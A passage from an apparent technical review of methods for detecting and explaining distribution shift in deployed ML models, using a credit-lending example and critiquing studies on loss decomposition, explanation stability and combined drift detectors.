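With outcomes for some of the new cases, a lender can measure the loss instead of estimating it. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide the increase into three parts. Let P be the reference distribution and Q the new one, and let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the model's expected loss for applicants with features x before and after. A comparison of R_P and R_Q makes sense only for applicants who occur in both samples, so the method introduces a shared distribution S that covers only such applicants:

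E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

Here E_S, for example, is an average over the shared distribution. The first part is the cost of meeting more of the hard cases that the model already knew. The second is the cost of a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. The third is the cost of inputs that were rare or absent in training. Cai and colleagues choose a shared distribution that is largest where both samples have many cases:

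s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]

Suppose the lender starts to attract applicants with no credit history at all, while risk rises for everyone else.

| Credit history | Share before | Share after | Shared distribution | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 80% | 40% | ⅔ | 5% | 8% |
| Short | 20% | 40% | ⅓ | 15% | 18% |
| None | 0% | 20% | 0 | – | 30% |

For long histories, the formula gives 0.8 × 0.4 / 1.2 = 0.267, and for short ones 0.2 × 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.133, so their shares are two-thirds and one-third. The overall error rises from 7 to 16.4 per cent. Under the shared distribution, it is 8.3 per cent with the old error rates and 11.3 per cent with the new ones. Of the 9.4-point increase, 1.3 points therefore come from more frequent hard cases, 3.0 from the changed relation and 5.1 from rare or unseen applicants.

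In real data p and q are unknown, but a classifier that separates old cases from new ones is enough to estimate the weights. If the two samples are the same size, each old case is weighted in proportion to its estimated probability of being new, and each new case in proportion to its estimated probability of being old, so cases that are hard to classify count most.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on models that predict from census data whether a person has a job. They built each shift so that they knew its cause. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points, with standard errors of up to about 1.3.

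| Shift | More hard cases | Changed relation | Rare or unseen inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| From West Virginia to Maryland, education left out | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Trained only on people up to 25, applied to all ages | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Trained mostly on people up to 25, applied to all ages | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |

A suitable remedy raised accuracy in each case. Adding education to the features raised it in Maryland from 61 to 70 per cent. Training on more people of all ages raised it from 66 to 73. For the model trained mostly on young people, reweighting the existing data was enough to raise accuracy from 69 to 80.

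The last case also shows that the parts do not translate directly into remedies. Its largest part was for rare or unseen inputs, which would normally suggest collecting more data, but reweighting needed no more data. The original student campaign brings in no new kind of applicant, yet the formula attributes 2.4 of its 4 points to rare or unseen cases and 1.6 to hard cases becoming more common. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the border between these two parts can be arbitrary, so it is safer to add them up and check separately whether the new data contain applicants unlike any in training.

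The method needs fewer labels than retraining, but the labeled cases must represent all the new cases, not just accepted applicants. The formula also does not apply to measures such as the F1 score, which are not averages over individual cases.

### Which groups lost most, and why?

An overall fall of two points may be a fall of 20 points for a tenth of the applicants. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, therefore look for groups that have lost a lot before they look for an explanation. Their method, SHIFT, needs labels from both samples. It divides the increase in loss within a group A into two parts:

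E_Q[R_Q | A] − E_P[R_P | A] = (E_Q[R_P | A] − E_P[R_P | A]) + E_Q[R_Q − R_P | A]

For the applicants in the earlier example who have a credit history, the error rose from 7 to 13 per cent. Three points of that rise came from the higher proportion of short histories in this group, and three from higher risk.

SHIFT tests each part separately. The null hypothesis is that no group above a chosen minimum size has lost more than a tolerance τ in performance through that part. Searching many groups and testing them on the same data would turn up one that looks worse by chance, so SHIFT uses half of the data to find a candidate group and the other half to test it.

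If a test finds such a group, SHIFT looks for the features responsible. For every feature or set of features, it works out how the loss would have changed if nothing else had shifted, and tests whether this leaves any group with an unexplained change in loss greater than τ. It rejects the explanations that do and reports the rest as candidates. A candidate is therefore an explanation that the data have not ruled out, but not necessarily one they support. With little data, the list of candidates may be long because SHIFT will rule out few explanations.

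Singh and colleagues simulated shifts that affected only one group, with 8,000 cases in each sample. When the relation between features and outcome changed, SHIFT detected the change in 56 per cent of runs, compared with 26 per cent for a kernel test of independence and 6 per cent for MMD. When the inputs changed, SHIFT detected it in 94 per cent of runs, the kernel test in 0 per cent and MMD in 46 per cent. SHIFT was less good at describing the affected group, which it recovered with an accuracy of 74 per cent in the first simulation and only 42 per cent in the second. A lender therefore has more reason to trust its detection of a shift than its description of the group.

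In another simulation, two features shifted, but one of them affected neither the model nor the outcome. A KS test flagged both, while SHIFT correctly identified only the relevant one.

One test of SHIFT used a model trained in Nebraska to predict who has public health insurance. In Louisiana, the model's accuracy was 13.7 points lower on average, and 19.4 points lower in a group that made up half of the population. SHIFT identified demographic features as a possible explanation. Updating the model only for the affected group, and only with these features, raised its AUC from 0.69 to 0.75, while retraining it for everyone raised it to 0.73. The confidence intervals of the two updates overlap, so this is weak evidence that the targeted update is better.

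The second case is more convincing. Singh and colleagues studied a model that predicts unplanned hospital readmissions. When they moved it from an academic hospital to one that serves poorer patients, its accuracy fell by 6.1 points overall and by 15.4 points for 42 per cent of the patients. The number of previous emergency visits was the leading candidate to explain both the change in the inputs and the change in their relation to the outcome. The researchers suspected that this feature meant something different at the second hospital, and found that the two hospitals had extracted it differently. After they corrected this, the test for changed inputs no longer found a group with a significant loss of accuracy.

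The failed connection to the credit bureau would also have two effects, raising the share of people recorded as having short histories and lowering the default rate among them from 15 to 8.3 per cent. The student campaign would change only the share. Once the lender knows the outcomes, it could therefore tell the two events apart even without a log of failed lookups.

### Causes and accounting

The parts in each of these divisions add up to the total change, but they do not necessarily identify its cause. Suppose a model predicts repayment for everyone, so that its error equals the default rate, and the only recorded feature is a recent house move. When the fraud ring doubled the default rate from 10 to 20 per cent, the model's error rose by 10 points. The three-part formula assigns 9.1 of those points to a changed relation between features and outcome, because both movers and non-movers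 now default more often. Cai and colleagues also allow a division by the label instead of the features. This version assigns all 10 points to the higher number of defaulters and none to a changed relation, because the model is still wrong about every defaulter and right about everyone else. Both calculations are correct, so telling which one describes what happened requires knowing about the fraud ring.

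The choice of features matters just as much. In the Maryland example, the relation between features and employment changed only because the researchers had left out education. They also compared two neural networks trained on the same satellite images, one with ordinary training and one with DANN, a method that makes old and new images hard to tell apart in the network's internal features. Both lost about 7 points of accuracy on newer images. When the researchers analyzed the loss using each network's own features, a changed relation between features and labels accounted for none of it in the ordinary network and 5.3 points in the DANN network. The images and labels were the same, so the difference came from the networks.

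A division is causal if each part corresponds to something that could have changed on its own, and if that change alone would have had the stated effect. *Why Did the Model Fail?* (2023) aims for such a division by attributing a loss of performance to changes in the mechanisms that generate the data. Suppose job losses reduce applicants' incomes, and their debts rise as a result, but the relationship between income and debt stays the same. Both features have shifted, so a division by features would give each a share of the effect. A causal division would attribute the whole effect to the mechanism that generates incomes, because only that mechanism has changed.

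To do this, the lender has to know that income affects debts and not the reverse. Decker and colleagues object that nobody has such complete knowledge in practice. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) and its successor, SHIFT, don't need a detailed causal graph. SHIFT instead tests whether a simple candidate shift fits the data, though a good fit does not prove that the shift is the cause. In the hospital case, the cause became clear only when the researchers examined how the data had been extracted.

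ShapShift is causal in a narrower sense. If the model is a decision tree, changing the frequency at a split changes the tree's average prediction by the calculated amount. ShapShift does not explain why the frequency changed. In one experiment by Bewley and colleagues, predicted coverage by public health insurance rose by 6 points. ShapShift attributed 4.2 points to a change among disabled people, whose share living in Alaska fell from 78 to 29 per cent. The share fell because the researchers had mixed the data from different states in different proportions. For a neural network, even the narrower claim can fail, because the separate tree may split on a feature that the network does not use but that is correlated with one it does.

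Of these results, the repair gains in counterfactual model testing come closest to a causal claim that a lender can check, because the lender can repair a connection and then compare the model's performance with the forecast. The forecast covers only the faults that the lender has logged, and it groups all changes in the population together without separating their causes. Repairing a real fault is also not guaranteed to help. In the last week of the streaming simulation, replacing outdated activity data with current data lowered the F1 score.

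## How reliable are explanations as evidence of drift?

When the attributions in the lender's monitor change, the cause may be the applicants, the model or the method that computes the explanations. The method can also hide a change by producing the same attributions every month. An explanation is stable if it looks the same over time, and it has fidelity if the features it names drive the model's output.

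Suppose the lender's model uses only income for applicants with long credit histories and only debts for those with short ones. Faithful explanations cite income for 80 per cent of applicants before the student campaign and for 40 per cent afterwards, so they are not stable even though they describe the model correctly throughout.

Now suppose there is no campaign, but a programming error makes the explanation software label the contribution of income as occupation, a feature the model ignores. Every month the software lists occupation as the main feature for 80 per cent of applicants, so the explanations are stable but wrong. The lender could find the error by changing an applicant's occupation and seeing that the prediction stays the same.

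### Old explanations of a fraud detector

Samuel Ozechi used a check of this kind in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (October 2026), with the same 590,540 online transactions as Solozobov's companion study. Ozechi trained on the earliest 60 per cent and divided the rest chronologically into four windows of 59,054 transactions.

The detector is an isolation forest, which learns without labels. Each tree splits the transactions at random values of random features. An unusual transaction is separated from the rest after fewer splits than an ordinary one, which gives it a higher anomaly score. One forest was not updated after the training period. Four others, with the same settings, each learned from one of the later windows.

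ExIFFI, an explanation method for such forests, follows a transaction down each tree. At every split, it divides the number of training cases before the split by the number left on the transaction's side, and adds the result to the score of the feature used in the split. If a split leaves the transaction among 10 of 1,000 cases, the feature's score rises by 100.

To measure fidelity, Ozechi replaced the five features with the most credit by their medians from the training period and computed

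|score after − score before| / score before

For the frozen forest, the average change fell from 3.5 per cent in the first window to 3.2 per cent in the fourth, a relative decline of 9 per cent. For the other forests, the decline was between 4 and 11 per cent. Meanwhile, the explanations looked fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.81 to 0.83 between the frozen forest's orders of importance in consecutive windows.

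Ozechi sensibly concludes that fidelity needs its own monitoring, but the decline in fidelity is ambiguous. The measure depends on how much the top five features matter as well as on whether they are the right five. Credit had spread over more features, and the top five's share had fallen from 18 to 17 per cent, so even a perfect explanation might name five features that move the score less.

The study also tests whether old explanations fit new models. Ozechi replaced the frozen forest's top five features in the input to a newer forest, and compared the effect with that of replacing the newer forest's own top five. The table shows the average change in the newer forest's score, in per cent.

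| Window | Newer forest's own top five | Frozen forest's top five | Five random features | Frozen ÷ own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 0.21 | 0.72 |

The old explanations remained relevant, with at least 13 times the effect of random features. But their effect was 23 to 28 per cent smaller than that of new explanations, and this gap did not grow. (Ozechi describes the newer forests in two ways. In the methods, each learns from a single window. In the account of this test, each learns from all the data up to its window.)

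A gap that is present from the first window and does not grow may have little to do with drift. Isolation forests split at random, so even if two forests were trained on the same transactions, each forest's explanations would probably fit that forest better than the other. Ozechi did not measure the gap between two such forests. If it is also about 25 per cent, refitting alone accounts for the result. The advice to regenerate explanations after every update would be right either way.

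### Was there really no concept shift?

Ozechi presents the data as a case of covariate shift without concept shift. KS tests were significant for between 54 and 70 per cent of the 376 features in each window, but most of the changes were small. The mean Jensen–Shannon divergence stayed below 0.002, which agrees with Solozobov's finding that the inputs hardly changed.

The evidence against concept shift is weaker. Ozechi trained a classifier to separate old transactions from new ones, and adding the fraud label did not significantly improve its accuracy of 68 to 70 per cent. But only 3 to 4 per cent of transactions are fraudulent, so the label could not have helped much. If the fraud rate stayed at 3.5 per cent and half of all fraud moved to kinds of transaction that previously had none, knowing the label would raise the best possible accuracy by less than two points.

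In a second test, a random forest trained to detect fraud ranked transactions about as well in the later windows as in the training period, as measured by ordinary AUC. AUC barely changes if the risk of every transaction falls by the same proportion.

The isolation forests, however, became much worse at finding fraud. The area under the precision–recall curve summarises the trade-off between the share of flagged transactions that are fraudulent and the share of fraud that gets flagged. It fell by 45 to 49 per cent between the first and last windows, for the retrained forests as well as the frozen one. The fraud rate in the four windows was 4.32, 3.49, 3.13 and 3.75 per cent. A detector that guesses at random has an area equal to the fraud rate, so its area would have fallen by only 13 per cent. The forests also kept getting worse between the third and fourth windows, even though fraud became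 more common.

Covariate shift could explain the rest. An isolation forest flags unusual transactions, so a rise in unusual but legitimate ones would lower its precision without any change in P(Y|X). Precision would also fall if fraudsters had learned to make their transactions look ordinary, but that would be a concept shift.

Ozechi also calls the changing fraud rate a label shift, which in the strict sense contradicts the premise, because a label shift changes P(Y|X), as with the fraud ring. Here it would lower the risk of a transaction previously at 50 per cent to 42 per cent. The tests did not detect a concept shift, but Ozechi goes too far in ruling one out as the cause of the detector's decline.

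### Shifts that come from the explainer

New background data can change an attribution even if the model and the case stay the same, as in the student campaign. The change can also reverse the attribution's sign. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives the example of a model g = x₁ − x₂² and a case where x₁ = 16 and x₂ = 4. If the background values of x₂ are spread evenly between 2 and 5, the average of x₂² is 13, and the Shapley value of x₂ is 13 − 16 = −3. If they are spread evenly between 2 and 8, the average is 28 and the Shapley value is 28 − 16 = +12, so x₂ appears to raise the prediction instead of lowering it.

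According to *RelShap* (2026), the choice of reference data hardly affects explanations as long as the data resemble the training data, but heavily skewed reference data can distort explanations substantially.

Even when the population is unchanged, the explanation depends on which cases are in the background sample. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, reran SHAP, a widely used family of methods for estimating Shapley values, with different random samples of 100 background cases. In one example, a neural network refused a loan with high confidence. The main reasons in the first run were the loan amount, existing credit lines and loan duration, while in the second they were savings, the checking account and credit history.

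On a loan dataset with 45,000 cases, the most important feature differed between two runs of the same type of network in 43 per cent of comparisons. The attributions changed very little, but small changes can reorder features of similar importance. This noise especially affects monitors that track rankings.

Summarising the background by cluster centres made the attributions much more consistent across runs. On the same loan data, however, it put them roughly three to eight times as far from the attributions computed with the full training data as a random sample did. Hwang and colleagues point out that a different background defines a different target, so this gap is not simply an error. Still, a team that chose its explainer for stability alone would not notice the gap.

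Such noise does not average out over thousands of applicants if they all share one background sample. Suppose income has a standard deviation of €20,000 and the lender draws 100 new background applicants every month. The average background income then typically differs by about €2,800 between two months. In a linear model, this shifts every applicant's attribution for income by 0.14 standard deviations, which gives a KS distance of about 0.056. With 50,000 applicants in each sample, the critical distance is 0.0086, so the lender would find a highly significant explanation shift in data that had not changed, and adding more applicants would make this false result more significant.

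Observational Shapley values also depend on the correlations between features. Let the model's output be income, x₁, and let it ignore debts, x₂, with both normally distributed and measured in standard deviations from their means. If their correlation is ρ, the observational Shapley values are

S₁ = x₁ − ρx₂/2 and S₂ = ρx₂/2

If the lender re-estimates the correlation from new data and finds that it has risen from 0.2 to 0.6, the attribution for any given level of debt triples, even though the model still ignores debt.

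Refitting a model can also change its explanations, because models with similar predictions can rely on different features. Hwang and colleagues trained models on the same data with different random seeds. On two small datasets, with 392 and 988 cases, changing the seed generally altered the explanations more than drawing a new background did. On two datasets of about 45,000 cases, changing the background had the larger effect.

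### Comparing two undrifted samples

The lender can measure all these effects together by looking for an explanation shift where there is none:

1. Draw two samples from a period without drift, as large as those in the real comparison.
2. Run the complete explanation procedure on each, and repeat every step that changes from month to month, such as drawing a background, estimating correlations or refitting the model.
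3. Compute the usual measure of explanation shift between the two.
4. Repeat this many times, and treat a real shift as evidence only if it exceeds, say, 95 per cent of the results.

In the income example, two undrifted samples with separate backgrounds would often differ by a KS distance of 0.05, so a measured distance of 0.05 would not be evidence of drift. If the lender used the same background for both samples, undrifted samples would usually differ by less than 0.01, and 0.05 would be strong evidence. The control also shows which parts of the procedure are worth holding constant.

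For a retrained-model comparison, the two models must be trained on separate samples from the same period. For Ozechi's study, it would be enough to train two forests on the same window with different seeds and compute the ratio in the last column of the table.

Random samples from the same period have the same mix of weekdays and seasons, so comparing them understates how much explanations vary in normal operation. Comparing two ordinary past months is a stricter control, provided somebody knows that nothing important changed between them. The held-out baseline that Mougan and colleagues used for their Explanation Shift Detector accounts for sampling noise but not ordinary variation over time.

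### Do explanations of networks shift before the model fails?

The evidence so far comes from tables, where a column such as "income" means the same thing every month. *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (Szandala and Raczkowski, 2026) studies graphs, which are networks of nodes joined by edges, such as linked Bitcoin transactions. Its explainer scores how much each edge contributes to the model's classification.

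A naive comparison over time shows a change here even when there is no drift. Renumbering the nodes leaves a network unchanged, but it moved the naive measure of lost importance by 0.69 on artificial graphs and 0.83 on real ones, because "the edge between nodes 3 and 7" now referred to a different edge. Renumbering had no effect once edges were grouped by how many connections the nodes at each end have.

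They also tested whether explanations can give early warning of failure. Suppose a model can recognise a class from either of two patterns, A and B. If A fades first, the explanations shift to B while the predictions remain correct, and the model fails only when B fades too. The researchers simulated such shifts, running each kind 30 times. They defined failure using the model's prediction sets, which are lists of possible labels that should contain the true label 90 per cent of the time.

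The explanation alarm came a median of 13 steps before the prediction sets failed when the nodes of pattern A gradually disappeared, but it gave no early warning when both patterns collapsed together. The main explanation measure never raised an alarm when the number of irrelevant edges grew, although the prediction sets failed in all 30 runs. It reacted 14 steps too late when edges of pattern A were rerouted through new nodes. A second measure, added after this failure, gave warning 8.5 steps ahead but was less specific.

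Szandala and Raczkowski added an artificial, gradual two-stage drift to real Bitcoin transaction data. The main measure detected it in all 15 repetitions, a median of 27 steps before the model's errors rose. It raised no false alarms in 15 undrifted streams, though with so few streams the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 18 per cent. None of the label-free signals gave warning of a real event in the data, the sudden closure of a darknet market. Early warning is therefore possible when the pattern a model relies on fades slowly and the model has a second pattern to fall back on. Nobody has yet shown this for a gradual, harmful drift that occurred naturally on graphs.

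### Concepts in images and text

For images and text, researchers have mostly monitored concepts or a network's internal features. A sparse autoencoder converts a neural network's internal activity into a list of features, only a few of which are active for any one input. Ideally, each feature represents one concept, such as stripes.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) used such features to recognise individual images unlike those in the large photograph collection ImageNet. On eight collections with new kinds of content, the method had an average AUC of 0.924 with one network, compared with 0.894 for the best of seven alternatives. With a second network it was hardly better than the best alternative (0.896 against 0.893). Corrupted photographs stood out most in the network's earlier layers and some other shifts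 in the final one, so monitoring a single layer can miss a shift.

The researchers also had an AI model label the features and checked whether the labels of the active features fitted the image. The labels fitted shifted images less well than normal ones. A poor fit can therefore be a sign of shift, but it also means the labels are least reliable on the images that most need explaining.

Two other studies are closer to monitoring a whole population. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) tracked concepts inside CLIP, a model that matches images with text, across photographs of cars from different years. The strength of each concept correlated with the true share of cars it described, at 0.85 for yellow cars and 0.71 for convertibles. The results could be checked because the true shares were known, but only for these two concepts.

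*DriftScope* (2026) compares the output of image generators before and after they are adapted, for example to remove nudity. As a control, it also compares two sets of images from the same unadapted generator, made with different random seeds. The control's concept scores were close to 0.5, meaning no difference, while adapted generators had many scores near 0 or 1, including for concepts that the adaptation had not targeted.

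A language model's internal features can shift even when the task has not changed. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, in experiments on eight language models, rewording a request activated a different combination of features, and some of these changes recurred consistently across rewordings. However, *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) finds that small shifts in prompts, detectable with sparse autoencoders, can lower scores on standard tests. A monitor of such features would therefore need harmless rewordings among its undrifted samples.

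These features are also probably not the best ones to monitor. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activity and tested them on eight shifted datasets, some in another language. Classifiers based on sparse features often did worse than plain logistic regression.

All these explanations have to be interpreted after a shift has appeared. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, warn that an explanation produced afterwards may not match what triggered a black-box detector. One version of their method uses the explanation itself to detect the shift. A language model proposes concepts that may have become more common, and the monitor bets on them before it receives the next text.

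Suppose 10 per cent of older medical notes mention a certain drug. With a moderate stake, the monitor multiplies its wealth by 1.45 if the next note mentions the drug and by 0.95 if it does not. On average, its wealth stays the same while the share remains at 10 per cent, but grows by 15 per cent per note if the share rises to 40 per cent. An alarm then identifies the concept that produced the gains.

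Zhou and colleagues tested their monitors on three streams of text or images, including data from an AI system that writes clinical notes. Monitors that learned what to look for detected shifts faster than fixed monitors with the same false-alarm level. Concept-based monitors were fastest when the shift involved only a few concepts that people can name. For more complex shifts, people could still use the concepts to guide their search for a cause. The guarantee on false alarms is exact only as the number of older notes approaches infinity, but 30 were enough in the experiments.

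### Missing answers and missing users

Explanations of drift are hard to verify because the correct explanation is seldom known. Stefanowski notes that few datasets include a correct explanation, even for models that never change. He cites experiments in which explanations left out relevant features even though they reproduced the model's predictions well. Most existing measures also apply to an explanation at a single moment, so they cannot be used to evaluate an explanation of what changed between two moments.

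User studies are just as scarce. Stefanowski cites a review of 381 papers on explanation methods, in which only 5 per cent of the papers focused explicitly on a deeper evaluation. His own group's experience suggests that such studies need care. A student compared three methods for highlighting the important parts of animal photographs. Their different graphical styles confused people in the pilot test, so she had to redraw all the explanations in one format before 148 people could rate them. The ratings show which explanations people preferred, but not whether they understood the model better.

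Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) measured decisions as well as opinions in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*. Their 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews, each with one of eight kinds of Shapley explanation or with none. No kind of explanation reliably improved accuracy, but several made people more confident. The usual technical measures, including one of fidelity, did not predict which explanations people would find clear. An explanation can therefore pass the median-replacement test and still not help an analyst.

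These participants judged single cases, which is a different task from diagnosing drift. A suitable experiment would give analysts monitoring reports on data with planted shifts and on undrifted data, with and without explanations, and count how often they named the right cause or correctly reported no change. The hospital records in which Lundberg and colleagues swapped the labels of two operating rooms would be good material because the cause of the shift is known.

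## Does combining signals find more than the best single signal?

Each signal misses some shifts, so a lender may run several and investigate whenever any of them raises an alarm. This rule catches every shift that the best single signal catches, but it also includes every signal's false alarms. A fair comparison must therefore set the combined rule and the best single signal to the same false-alarm rate.

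### A framework that always raised an alarm

Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, combine four signals to monitor a frozen model:

- a domain classifier, which is a classifier two-sample test on the inputs
- an estimate of performance based on the model's confidence
- the order of the features with the largest average attributions, computed with TreeSHAP, a fast way to get Shapley values for tree models
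- the most important features of a surrogate, a single decision tree fitted to imitate the model's predictions

The framework compares the old and new feature lists in two ways. Overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Rank agreement is the share of places with the same feature on both lists. If the last of five features moves to first place and the other four each drop one place, overlap is still 100 per cent but rank agreement is 0. The framework flags the model for an audit if overlap or rank agreement falls below a limit, or if either of the other two signals raises an alarm.

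Zafar and colleagues trained random forests and boosted trees on five tabular datasets: a US survey of consumer spending, the COMPAS records of criminal defendants, German credit records, crime statistics for American communities, and synthetic data. They then altered the test inputs but kept the labels. For Gaussian noise, they added random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For uniform noise, they multiplied values by random factors between 1.5 and 3.5 and shifted them up or down by an amount chosen to reduce performance substantially. In another test, they applied models trained on the 2017–2019 spending surveys to data from the pandemic year 2020, without adding noise.

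They call the added noise covariate drift, but it also weakens the relation between recorded features and outcomes, so P(Y|X) changes too, as it did when the lender's connection to the credit bureau failed.

With two models per test, there were 22 conditions. The table shows seven of them.

| Data and model | AUC before | AUC after | TreeSHAP: places kept, of 5 | Surrogate: places kept, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
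| Spending, Gaussian noise, forest | 0.870 | 0.870 | 5 | 1 |
| German credit, Gaussian noise, forest | 0.757 | 0.757 | 5 | 3 |
| COMPAS, Gaussian noise, forest | 0.708 | 0.706 | 5 | 3 |
| Synthetic, Gaussian noise, forest | 0.947 | 0.846 | 5 | 4 |
| Spending, uniform noise, boosted trees | 0.854 | 0.795 | 5 | 1 |
| Communities, uniform noise, forest | 0.902 | 0.811 | 1 | 0 |
| Spending in 2020, boosted trees | 0.856 | 0.829 | 2 | 3 |

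The framework raised an alarm in all 22 conditions, but all of them contained drift, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. An alarm that was always on would have achieved the same result. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on detecting real drift and that tests without drift are still needed.

The results also give no evidence that the combination beats its best single signal. The surrogate's five main features changed order in every condition, so the surrogate alone would have raised all 22 alarms. It would still have done so with limits of 70 per cent instead of 100 for overlap and rank agreement.

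The surrogate is a doubtful signal, however, because Zafar and colleagues refitted it to the disturbed data. The monitored model was frozen, but they were comparing two different trees, and *ReasonX* found that small trees can differ even when they come from two halves of the same unchanged dataset. In the German credit example, two of the surrogate's features swapped places even though the forest's AUC did not change. Among the forests with Gaussian noise in the table, the surrogate changed least on the synthetic data, where performance fell most. Fitting two surrogates to separate undrifted samples would show how much reordering is normal.

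### Were the attributions wrong to stay silent?

Zafar and colleagues conclude that attributions can look stable while a model's reliability collapses. The forest on synthetic data supports this, since its AUC fell from 0.947 to 0.846 while its five largest attributions kept their order. The spending survey with Gaussian noise does not support it, because performance held and a monitor meant to warn of harm should not have raised an alarm.

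The other conditions are just as mixed. If a loss of more than 0.02 in AUC counts as harmful, 11 of the 22 shifts were harmful. The order of the top five attributions changed in nine of those 11 and in four of the 11 harmless shifts. The combined framework raised an alarm for all 22, so the attributions alone were better at separating harmful shifts from harmless ones. This advantage disappears if the threshold is 0.05, because the order then changed in three of the five harmful shifts and ten of the 17 harmless ones.

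The most worrying example comes from the COMPAS data. When Zafar and colleagues strongly disturbed age and race, the forest's false-positive rate (the share of non-reoffenders it predicted would reoffend) rose from 37.8 to 70.4 per cent for the protected group and from 10.2 to 36.2 per cent for the privileged group. Accuracy fell by only about four points in each group. Age was not among the five largest attributions before or after the change, so a monitor tracking only those five would not have flagged age.

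A much simpler signal, the share of the protected group predicted to reoffend, would probably have worked. If half of the group reoffended, these figures imply that this share rose from 52 to 80 per cent. Predictions can be counted before labels arrive, but the framework does not test their distribution. Zafar and colleagues write that the framework includes performance estimates for each group, but its alarm rule uses none, and they calculated the false-positive rates from the labels afterwards.

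The stable rankings also don't contradict Mougan and colleagues, who found that the distributions of attributions can change while their order stays the same. Added noise can have this effect too. Suppose a linear model uses several independent, normally distributed features with a standard deviation of 1, and Gaussian noise of the same size reaches all of them. Every feature's average absolute attribution grows by a factor of 1.4, so their order stays the same. But the KS distance between each feature's old and new attributions is 0.083, well above the critical distance of 0.027 for two samples of 5,000, roughly the size of the survey's test set. (The logistic regression that Mougan and colleagues usually use as a detector would miss this change, since the average attributions do not move.)

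Zafar and colleagues instead say the stability arises because local methods perturb the data around one case and fit a simple model there. LIME does this, but TreeSHAP calculates its values from the branches of the trees, so the stability more likely comes from the information lost in the ranking.

### Any alarm, or a majority?

Suppose three signals each have a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in a week without drift, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one of them raises an alarm is

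1 − 0.95³ = 0.143

A lender that checks weekly would get 7.4 false alarms a year, compared with 2.6 from a single signal. To bring the combined rate back to 5 per cent, it would have to run each signal at 1.7 per cent, which would make each one less sensitive.

A majority vote has the opposite effect. The chance that at least two of the three signals raise a false alarm is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.007

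or about one false alarm in two and a half years. The lender could loosen each signal's level to 13.5 per cent and still have a combined rate of 5 per cent.

The better rule depends on how many signals respond to the shift. Suppose each signal is a standard one-sided test that would catch a certain shift 60 per cent of the time when run alone at the 5 per cent level. The table gives the percentage of shifts each rule catches at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

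| Rule | All three signals respond | Only one signal responds |
|---|---|---|
| The signal that responds, alone | 60 | 60 |
| Any of the three | 80 | 43 |
| At least two of the three | 88 | 20 |

Combining helps when several signals respond to the same shift and their errors are independent. When only one responds, the other two use up part of the permitted false alarms and contribute almost nothing. But the lender may not know in advance which signal will respond, and the "any" rule protects it against picking the wrong one. The rule catches 43 per cent of the shifts in the last column, while picking one of the three signals at random would catch only 23 per cent on average.

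These figures assume that each signal raises false alarms at its intended rate. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, checked this by simulating 30 days of monitoring on income data that did not change. The population stability index, which compares binned shares and is common in credit scoring, raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 cases, on 29 days with batches of 100, and on fewer than two days with batches of 200. An "any" rule that included this index at 100 cases per day would therefore raise a false alarm almost every day, however good its other signals were.

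The KS test had the opposite problem. With 14 features each tested at the 5 per cent level, it should have raised an alarm on about 15 days out of 30 if one significant feature were enough, but it averaged less than 0.5. Singh also writes that a Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the counts with and without it are identical. A team should therefore measure the false-alarm rate of its complete procedure instead of trusting the nominal level. When Singh gradually added up to 20 years to people's ages, the KS test detected as many as 90 per cent of the drifted days and MMD almost none, so adding MMD to the KS test would have helped little.

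An "any" rule can work if its limits are strict enough. In *Drift-Aware RL-based Wavelet Denoising for Network-Traffic Anomaly Detection* (2026), such a rule detected 91.5 per cent of artificial drifts in network signals and raised false alarms on 1.2 per cent of signals without drift. It detected nearly all changes in mean or variance but was less reliable for changes in structure.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) compares combined signals with the best single signal. The best classifier detected 46 of 49 shifts, the best pair detected 48, and a third classifier added no detections. Each classifier kept its original threshold, so the pair was also allowed more false alarms, which may explain the two extra detections.

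### A vote among four detectors

Alam, Rahman and Sadeqa (2026), in *DriftGuard*, use voting to monitor sales forecasts. Their system raises an alarm when at least three of four detectors agree:

- a comparison of recent forecast errors with those from a stable period
- statistical tests on the input features
- an autoencoder trained on the errors from stable periods
- a cumulative sum of the errors, which grows when forecasts are consistently too high or too low

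The researchers tested the vote on 30,490 series of daily sales at Walmart stores. Starting on a known day, they altered the sales data for a random fifth of the products, for example by lowering sales by 20 per cent or tripling their variation. The vote detected 97.8 per cent of the drifts after an average of 4.2 days, with a false-positive rate of 3.2 per cent. The error comparison alone detected 92 per cent and took 12 days. The statistical tests took six days and raised more false alarms.

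It is hard to tell how much of this improvement comes from voting, because Alam and colleagues did not give the detectors equal false-alarm rates. The average delay of 4.2 days is also puzzling, because a vote that needs three detectors cannot pass until the third-fastest has responded. Such a delay is possible only if the detectors were slow on different drifts or had looser limits when they voted.

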